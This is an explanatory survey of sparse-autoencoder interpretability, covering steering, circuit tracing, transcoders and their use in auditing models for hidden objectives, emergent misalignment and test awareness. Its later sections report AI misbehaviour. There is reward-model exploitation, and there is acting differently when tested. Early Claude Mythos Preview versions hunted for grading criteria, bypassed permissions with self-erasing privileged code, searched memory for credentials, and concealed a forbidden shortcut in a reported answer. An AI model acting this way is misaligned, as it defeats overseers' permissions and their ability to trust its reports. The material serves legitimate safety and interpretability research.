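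*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) also reported a positive result, but against a weaker baseline, the language model's own neurons. It found that partly suppressing latents gave more precise control over a concept. This supports the claim that latents are less polysemantic than neurons, but does not show whether they are better for control than a direction computed from labelled examples.

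### Steering the output language

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tested one kind of steering, making a model answer in a chosen language. The test used 70 questions in each of 32 languages, given to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the model answered in the target language and how relevant its answers were to the questions.

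Adding the difference between the average activations for two languages scored 84.5 on average. Changing language-specific neurons scored 80.1, and asking the model to use the language scored about 67. The SAE version scored 42.3, but its results varied widely by language. It scored 85.4 for Chinese and 10.0 for Japanese, where adding the difference directly scored 84.6.

This looks like a clean comparison, because both versions use a difference of averages. In the SAE version, the researchers computed the average latent values $\bar z$ for each language and added the normalised difference to the latents of the current token. They kept the reconstruction error, so the activation becomes

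$$x' = x + \alpha\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\frac{\bar z_{\mathrm{target}} - \bar z_{\mathrm{source}}}{\|\bar z_{\mathrm{target}} - \bar z_{\mathrm{source}}\|}$$

The decoder is linear, so decoding an average gives the same result as averaging the decoded values. If $\bar x$ is the average activation for a language and $\bar e$ the average reconstruction error, then

$$W_{\mathrm{dec}}(\bar z_{\mathrm{target}} - \bar z_{\mathrm{source}}) = (\bar x_{\mathrm{target}} - \bar x_{\mathrm{source}}) - (\bar e_{\mathrm{target}} - \bar e_{\mathrm{source}})$$

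The SAE version therefore adds the same direction as the direct method, minus whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. It does not select particular latents, so the test does not show whether an SAE can help by providing a few latents that capture a language and little else. By contrast, Cheng-Ting Chou and colleagues reported in 2025 that changing a single latent steered models to a target language with up to 90% success.

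Lost information could still explain a large gap, particularly for languages that were rare in the SAE's training data. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest reconstruction error and poor language coverage as causes. But they also had SAEs for only five layers, and the SAE version did best at the deepest, layer 25, so a later layer might have been better.

The strength $\alpha$ also means something different in the two versions. The direct method moves the activation by exactly $\alpha$, while in the SAE version the distance depends on the decoder directions. For example, if two latents rise equally and their decoder directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, the activation moves by only about $0.7\alpha$. The reported settings are also unclear. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, both scores in the comparison come from a strength of 5, but the main text of *CLaS-Bench* gives 15, the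 highest value tried, as the best strength for the SAE. Isolating the effect of the SAE would require using the same layers, matching the size of the change in the activation, and searching equally hard for good settings.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all these tests, the researchers knew the concept beforehand. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in their 2025 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. On this view, SAEs can still be useful despite the negative results on probing and steering, because researchers cannot train a probe for a concept nobody has thought of.

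Kantamneni and colleagues found two such cases. One was in a dataset where the task is to tell human-written texts from ones written by ChatGPT. A single latent achieved an AUC of 0.82, although it was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers therefore checked how the texts ended and found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A detector could therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything about style.

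They then checked whether they could have found this without an SAE. They ran the ordinary logistic regression probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile and looked at the tokens with the highest scores. These were also punctuation, so the baseline pointed to the same flaw.

The second case concerns CoLA, an established collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels did look wrong. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the language models may have been too strict, but both figures are high. A logistic regression probe also picked out sentences with wrong labels. However, on the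 sentences where the majority contradicted the label, the single latent was considerably more accurate than the probe, probably because the probe had learned from the faulty labels, while the latent's direction was learned without labels.

Smith and colleagues found a similar problem while preparing their harmful-intent data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. The cleaning also helped the linear probe, so its near-perfect score partly depends on work done with an SAE. They were not sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read the prompts by hand, though they thought the Pile baseline might also have revealed it.

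An SAE has some practical advantages for finding flaws in data. It can separate patterns that a probe combines into one direction, and its latents often already have descriptions. It can also come from a different model than the one under study, because the flaw is in the data. Smith and colleagues suggest using a model with public SAEs, such as Gemma 2, to check data intended for a larger model.

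In both cases from the study of 113 datasets, the researchers first used the SAE to find the problem, then tried the baseline once they knew what to look for. This shows that the baseline can expose the same flaws, but a fair test of discovery would give each method to people who do not already know about them.

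## 2025: Tracing computations and auditing models

Knowing which latents affect an answer does not show how they affect one another. In the 2024 experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, switching off the latents for Kobe Bryant, California or capitals made the answer "Sacramento" less likely. This result does not show whether the Bryant latent activates the California latent or each affects the answer separately. A map of such connections is called a circuit, and researchers began building circuits from latents in 2024.

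### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) presented an early method for tracing computations. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. They kept each SAE's reconstruction error and treated both the latents and the errors as parts of the language model.

To find the important parts for a task, they used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measured the model's preference $m$ as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a latent $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model reads the first input but the latent takes its value from the second:

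$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, so a separate run for every latent would take too long. A cheaper estimate multiplies the slope of $m$ by the change in the latent:

$$\mathrm{IE} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all latents at once. The estimate can fail when the slope changes between the latent's two values. Suppose $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and the latent $a$ goes from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the estimate is 0 because the slope at $a = 0$ is 0. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over ten points between the two values. Here, the slope is 1 at seven of the ten points, which gives $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$. They kept the latents and errors with large effects, then estimated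 the connections between them in a similar way.

They tested the circuits on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. To see how much of the model's performance a circuit explains, they set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured the remaining performance. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. The comparison favours the SAEs because each error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the error terms of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues later built much smaller circuits from neurons.

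One circuit handled sentences beginning with phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some latents detected whether the main subject was singular or plural, and others detected the end of the inserted clause and carried the number information to that point. The researchers reduced the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, but the reduced circuit explained only 21% of the model's performance.

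### Editing a classifier without new labels

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to repair a biased classifier. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender alone. Its circuit contained 67 latents. The researchers read texts that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, and switched these off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

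| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons switched off, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

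An accuracy of 50% on gender means the output no longer reveals it. The edited classifier came close to one trained on balanced data, although the researchers used no labels that separated gender from profession. An ordinary probe could not have done this, because the biased data gives it no way to tell gender from profession. This is an advantage for SAEs, but the evidence comes from one dataset and one very small model, and the people who judged the latents had designed the test and knew about the bias.

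### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations before and after an MLP, but it does not simplify the computation in between. To connect a latent before the MLP with one after it, researchers still have to go through thousands of polysemantic neurons. In 2024, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda proposed replacing the MLP itself with a transcoder. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from its input:

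$$L = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i, \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

In tests on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness to the model's predictions and interpretability.

Connections between latents then become easy to calculate. If latent $i$ in one layer writes the direction $d_i$ and latent $j$ in a later layer reads along $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ through the residual stream is

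$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

apart from a rescaling factor that the model applies to each activation. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.5 and latent $i$ has the value 4, latent $i$ adds 2 to the input of latent $j$.

In March 2025, Anthropic extended this idea in two companion papers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

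$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder used only latents in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it differs from what the model does. It does not show the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another over several layers, as they did in the ordinary transcoders.

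The largest cross-layer transcoder had 30 million latents and was trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. About 235 latents were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained one with 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model. When it replaced all of this model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

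### How an attribution graph works

A model that agrees with the original only half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in for each prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier token, at their values in the original model. These changes guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

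An attribution graph maps this corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible next tokens. The strength of each connection is the value of the earlier node multiplied by a fixed weight, and the strengths of the connections into a latent add up to its input before the threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove nodes with little direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, with a 20% reduction in the share of the behaviour explained.

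*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

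The researchers first labelled the latents and grouped those with similar roles. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the "capital" group as an example. Some of its latents respond mostly to the English word, while others also respond to questions about capitals in Chinese or to words for "capital" in several languages. The differences do not matter for this prompt. The simplified graph then contains these steps:

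1. The Dallas latents activate latents for Texas.
2. The capital latents activate latents that make the model name a capital, labelled "say a capital".
3. The Texas and "say a capital" latents together activate "say Austin" latents and also raise the probability of "Austin" directly.
4. A separate connection runs straight from Dallas to "say Austin".

According to the graph, the model both reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut.

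To check this on the original model, Lindsey and colleagues set each group of latents to a negative multiple of its value. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the "say a capital" latents, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" latents made the model continue with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with the California latents from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing them with latents for a place that is not a US state also changed the answer, but the researchers sometimes had to strengthen the new latents.

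The changed answers are the best evidence here. The researchers labelled and grouped the latents before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. The effects on other latents are weaker evidence because the editing method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer have to agree with the graph.

### Planning and invented reasoning

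Some of the graphs showed steps that were not visible in the output. Asked to continue a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". They found latents for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right latents.

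In another case, one step of a problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot compute unaided. The user had suggested a final answer of 4. The graph indicated that the model worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate result that would produce it, although the written steps looked like ordinary calculation. When the suggested answer changed, the steps changed to match. On a problem the model could solve, computing the square root of 0.64, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about both cases before they made the graphs, so the examples do not show how well the method would work in an open-ended search.

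### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small part of the computation.

Transcoder errors are one cause of failure. An error node sends input to later latents, but the graph does not show what produced the error. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

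Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph also cannot show why the model moved information from one token to another, only that it did. In one example, the model was asked in which year the Second World War ended, and it answered "B", the option for 1945. The graph traced this answer to a latent active on the token after "(B)". It left out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step determined where the attention went.

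Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by explaining attention patterns through pairs of latents and adding the explanations to the graphs. Latents' influence on attention can also be calculated from the weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated how the direction each latent writes affects what the next attention layer searches for and what it finds. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this influence was greatest in the middle layers. A latent that influences attention may not promote any recognisable word. By their criteria, only about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma models promoted a coherent group of tokens.

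The graphs also omit inactive latents, although their inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by the name of a famous person. Explaining why the model invented an answer requires explaining why these latents were inactive. Feature splitting is another problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve.

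They also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of edits. The estimated influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. The same edit had similar effects in the corrected and original models one layer later, but the effects diverged more with each further layer. This supports using graphs to form hypotheses about nearby steps, but long chains need checks at several points. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* lets outside researchers build such graphs for any model that has transcoders and test them with edits.

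### Why a successful edit can mislead

Most of the evidence for these circuits comes from edits. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that an edit can change a model's answer as expected but do so through a route that the unedited model does not use.

A small example shows how. Suppose two numbers in an activation matter. The first, $c$, is $+1$ when the right answer is "yes" and $-1$ when it is "no", but nothing later in the model reads it. The second, $d$, has a strong effect on the output but is zero on all normal prompts. The model gets the answer from somewhere else, through a signal $r$ that is also $+1$ or $-1$. The output is

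$$y = r + 3d$$

and a positive value means "yes". On a "yes" prompt $(c, d)$ is $(1, 0)$, and on a "no" prompt it is $(-1, 0)$.

A researcher proposes that the model stores the answer along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations seem consistent with this, since the component along $v$ is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". To test this, the researcher runs the "yes" prompt and replaces this component with its value from the "no" prompt. This moves the activation by $(-1, -1)$, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$. The output changes from $1$ to $1 - 3 = -2$, so the model answers "no".

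The edit worked only because it turned a difference in $c$ into a change in $d$, something the model never does by itself. Copying either number separately would have had no effect. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which numbers to separate, so the mistake is harder to notice.

The opposite error is also possible when a model computes an answer along two redundant routes. Switching off a latent on one route may change nothing, even though the model normally uses that latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent can also remain useful for controlling a model after the explanation of its role has failed. They recommend testing a proposed circuit by checking its intermediate steps and alternative routes as well as the final answer. The Dallas experiment did some of this by measuring the Texas and "say a capital" latents, although the editing method weakens that check.

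### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025, Anthropic also tested whether researchers could find a problem in a model without being told what it was. Samuel Marks, who had worked on feature circuits, and colleagues describe the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

They gave a model a hidden objective involving reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing a fictional study of flaws in these scores. According to the documents, reward models favour, for example, recipes with chocolate or poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, such as the one about poems, which suggested that it had learned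 a general objective of pleasing reward models.

Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour in the model and its cause, without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective.

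An SAE can help by linking a strange reply to the documents behind it. A researcher who notices chocolate in a soup recipe can see which latents are active on the reply, then read other texts that activate them. If those include articles on flaws in reward models, the objective is easy to guess. A text search of the training data could also find these articles, but the researcher would need to know what to search for. The game doesn't show how much this advantage of SAEs mattered, because the losing team had neither the weights nor the data. A fair test would have given some teams the data without an SAE, and others an SAE whose example texts did not include the invented documents.

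Lindsey and colleagues later studied the same model, this time knowing its objective, to see how the objective affects its answers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents on ordinary text and the invented documents, but not on conversations. In ordinary text, one latent was active almost only on passages about the fictional study or the flaws it described. When they formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations with an assistant, the latent was active on all 100. Without this format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem. The model had apparently linked the flaws to its role as an assistant, whatever the topic.

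The researchers then suppressed this latent and several related ones:

| Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an extra verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911, in an answer about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote, in the same answer | 56% | 0% |

By contrast, the model had received direct rewards for adding chocolate to recipes, and most of the influence on its suggestion of chocolate came from cooking latents unrelated to reward models. Suppressing the latents for the flaws still changed the suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables.

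The transcoder's training data included the invented documents, which made a matching latent much more likely. An auditor of an ordinary model might not have this advantage. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite probably miss an important computation, so failing to find a problem is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic nonetheless later used interpretability in audits of its commercial models.

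### Comparing two versions of a model

In many audits, an earlier version of the model is available, and the question is what further training has changed. Two separately trained SAEs are awkward for this, because their latents differ even when the models do not. In October 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a single dictionary for several sets of activations. These may come from different layers or from different models. For a base model A and a chat model B, the crosscoder computes one set of latent values from both activations and reconstructs each with its own decoder:

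$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^A x^A + W_{\mathrm{enc}}^B x^B + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^A z + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^B z + b^B$$

Each latent has a direction in each model. If the two directions have similar lengths, the models share the feature. If the direction in A is near zero in length, the feature appears to be new in B.

The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look new. It multiplies each latent's value by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, so it penalizes the latent's contribution to each model. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty shrinks each contribution by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if the contribution is smaller than that. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets contributions of 0.8 and zero, so the latent seems to belong to the chat model alone.

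In 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found this problem in crosscoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Many latents that seemed specific to the chat model also existed in the base model. Replacing the penalty with the BatchTopK rule greatly reduced these errors and revealed chat-specific latents that were easier to interpret.

### OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent

A single SAE can also be used on a model before and after further training, if that training leaves most features in place. OpenAI used this approach in June 2025 to investigate a puzzling result by Jan Betley and colleagues, who had trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

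In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first showed that the effect was not limited to code. Training on bad advice in a narrow field, such as health, also made models broadly misaligned. The team then looked for the cause in three steps:

1. They ran the original and the retrained model on the same prompts and passed both sets of activations through one SAE.
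2. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity had increased.
3. They steered the models with the highest-ranked latents to see which ones affected misalignment.

The last step is necessary because training on code or health advice also changes latents unrelated to malicious behaviour. Several latents that passed this step seemed to represent kinds of characters, or personas. The one with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona" latent.

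Adding the latent's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, while subtracting it from misaligned models made their answers less harmful. The first result alone would be open to Makelov and colleagues' objection that a large intervention can activate a pathway the model does not normally use. The evidence is stronger because the latent also became more active during training, without any edit, and subtracting it from the retrained models reduced the behaviour. The team concluded that narrow training on bad answers strengthens a persona the model had already learned from human writing, and that this persona then affects its answers on other topics.

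The latent's activity also distinguished misaligned models from others. In models trained on a mixture of good and bad answers, it could rise even when the share of bad answers was too small for the team's usual tests to detect misalignment. A developer could therefore monitor it during training and intervene early. A few hundred examples of good answers were enough to largely reverse the misalignment.

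The latent has been shown to work as a warning system only for this kind of failure. The team chose it by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and a different problem might not activate it. Simpler methods can also find a useful direction. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that they took the difference between average activations from misaligned and normal answers, and that removing the resulting direction reduced misalignment, even in models trained on other data. Their method needed examples of both kinds of answer but no SAE. The OpenAI team, however, could use the SAE to find texts that activate the latent, and these texts led them to the explanation in terms of personas.

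## 2025–2026: Use in safety reports and model training

OpenAI found the "toxic persona" latent in models it had deliberately trained on bad answers. Anthropic has run similar comparisons on models it was about to release, and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) describes what the company believed to be the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. As with Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic keeps the dictionaries private, so outsiders cannot test the latents' labels.

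### Comparing versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. One latent is numbered 1,016,802, so the SAE presumably had more than a million latents. Its sparsity and reconstruction error stayed stable on versions from other points in training, so they could use it to compare an early version with the final one. They ran both versions on several sets of prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had changed.

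One set of prompts contained honeypots, invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence before an audit. The latent whose activity rose most on these prompts responds to fake or suspicious content. Latents for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also rose strongly on some of the misalignment tests. For the honeypots, the researchers measured latent activity only on the prompts, so the increase cannot come from the model's own remarks about being tested. The latents' activity hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

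People still had to pick out these latents. The ten latents that increased most on the honeypots also include ones for colons in a data format and for JavaScript code, and people had replaced the automatic labels of the four latents above with their own. The researchers also had a reason to look for awareness of testing, because the model was writing more and more often that it was in a test.

They checked this finding with a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that needs no SAE. It exaggerates the difference between two models each time it chooses a token:

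$$\ell' = \ell_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{final}} - \ell_{\text{earlier}})$$

Here $\ell$ stands for the scores a model gives to the possible next tokens. With $\alpha = 1$, the model mentioned being in a test more frequently, and often earlier in its reply. This supports the conclusion that the tendency had grown, whether or not the latents' labels are accurate.

### What happened when researchers suppressed awareness of tests

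A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave worse in ordinary use. To test how much this affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten came from the SAE: the four latents above and six others, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". Anthropic computed the other four from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for the other.

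| Test | Replies that mention a test, before steering | Harmful actions before | Harmful actions after | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Ten randomly chosen latents, applied at the same strength, had a smaller effect on these mentions and led to no harmful actions. It is therefore unlikely that a push of that strength in just any direction would have made the model misbehave.

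In longer audits, another model invented a situation and played the people in it. In one, Claude managed a mine and learned that the mine's runoff was poisoning villages downstream. Without steering, Claude refused to continue and said the situation looked like a test. With the latent for fake or suspicious content suppressed, it kept maximising production. Most of the harmful behaviour in these audits was going along with bad instructions, and the model showed no sign of pursuing harmful goals of its own.

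The results suggest that awareness of testing accounts for only part of the model's good behaviour in tests. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive, and its rate of harmful actions on the honeypots sometimes rose above that of Claude Sonnet 4. The final version's rate stayed below Claude Sonnet 4's even with the most effective direction.

The suppression may not have needed an SAE. The directions from prompt pairs also reduced awareness and could produce harmful actions. The results don't allow a fair comparison between the two kinds of direction, because the researchers gave all the SAE latents the same length but left the prompt-pair directions at their natural lengths, which varied. The SAE's contribution was the list of concepts that had changed during training.

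Anthropic tested whether the four latents matter without steering by trying to predict harmful actions from the latents' activity in 1,000 replies to the honeypots from the earlier version. Among replies that did not mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. The latents seem to have some effect on the model's ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of the variation between replies.

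### Screening training transcripts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a broader use. In April 2026, Anthropic offered this model only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. The researchers again trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. They used it to search for worrying behaviour in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for successful answers:

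1. With automatically written pairs of texts, find latents for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how the training scores an answer).
2. Sample transcripts at intervals and record each latent's highest value in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if this value falls in the top 1% of values on a reference set.
4. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and drop groups where the model was, for example, only reading about deception or writing fiction.
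5. Read the most worrying groups by hand.

In one flagged transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model could not finish a task in a web browser, so it opened the application finder and used it to run shell commands. Latents for "snooping" and "security bypass" were active as it did so.

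The flags help choose which transcripts to read, but their number means little. If the pipeline used 50 unrelated latents, each with a threshold that 1% of ordinary transcripts exceed, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one. Anthropic does not report how many flagged transcripts contained a real problem or how many problems the latents missed. Without these numbers, nobody can tell whether the latents found more than a language model would have by reading the same transcripts.

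The labels are also easy to overinterpret. A latent for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model emptied some files that it had no tool to delete. A bug had left the tool out of the exercise, so the workaround was fairly reasonable. The latent's activity is evidence that the model linked its action with wrongdoing, but it does not show that the model felt guilty. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such a workaround could teach a model to ignore restrictions it regards as moral ones. The company sometimes corrected training problems that the screening had uncovered, but never used the latents' activity directly as a training signal.

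### Latents during a cover-up

In rare cases, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule and then concealed it. Anthropic examined two transcripts of this behaviour from internal coding sessions. It reports that it has not seen the behaviour in the final version.

In one session, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. In a comment, it gave the plausible reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Latents for backdoors and malware were active while it planned the change, and latents for strategic manipulation and concealment were active while it wrote and cleaned up the code.

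In the other session, the user had told the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. The model ran a search that was too broad, and it returned the answer anyway. The model submitted the answer without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Latents related to avoiding suspicion were active at that point. None of the worrying latents had been active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the search was an accident.

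That inference is weaker than the rest, because a latent can fail to activate on a case it would normally cover when a more specific latent activates instead. The model's written reasoning had also already shown that it was trying to look less suspicious, so the latents add the most information about the configuration file, where the comment gave an innocent explanation.

### A latent that works in both directions

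Another experiment on Claude Mythos Preview shows that a latent's label can be a poor predictor of its effect. The model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials, so it searched for them, eventually in the memory of a running program. A latent labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Based on the label, one would expect amplifying the latent to encourage the search and suppressing it to discourage the search.

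Suppressing and amplifying the latent both reduced the bad action. The model did not consider the search and tried ordinary methods when the latent was suppressed, and it more often called the task unsafe and refused when the latent was amplified. In some other situations, moderate amplification made the bad action more common and stronger amplification made it rarer. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the idea of the action and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has the greater effect at high strength.

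This makes the earlier suppression experiment harder to interpret. Anthropic had considered whether its test-awareness directions also represented something about ethics, and thought it unlikely because the texts that activate the latents are not about good or bad behaviour. But if a latent for unsafe code can also represent disapproval, a latent for suspicious content may also represent some general wariness. Suppressing it could then make the model less careful as well as less aware of the test.

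Ranking latents by how much they change during training was also less informative than one might hope. In Claude Mythos Preview, a latent's effect often changed during post-training, and the researchers found no clear relationship between its effect on behaviour and the shift in its activity. In some cases, they traced bad behaviour to its source with a plain text search of the training data for key phrases or commands.

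SAE latents were one of several tools in this audit. The researchers also tested how a panel of directions, including latents, emotion vectors and persona vectors, affected destructive actions such as deleting files without permission. Emotion and persona vectors are differences in average activations, for example between stories about calm characters and other stories. The three groups of directions with reliable effects contained only emotion and persona vectors. Directions for calm and relaxation made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while directions for frustration or perfectionism had the opposite effect.

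### Natural language autoencoders

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview also relied on a language model that describes activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) explained the method. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is meant to rebuild an activation from an interpretable description, but the description is a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latent values.

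The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The activation reconstructor (AR) receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

$$L = \|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where the symbol $\sim$ means that the verbalizer samples its text at random, as chatbots usually do. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to lower the error. Because one cannot take a derivative through a choice of words, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

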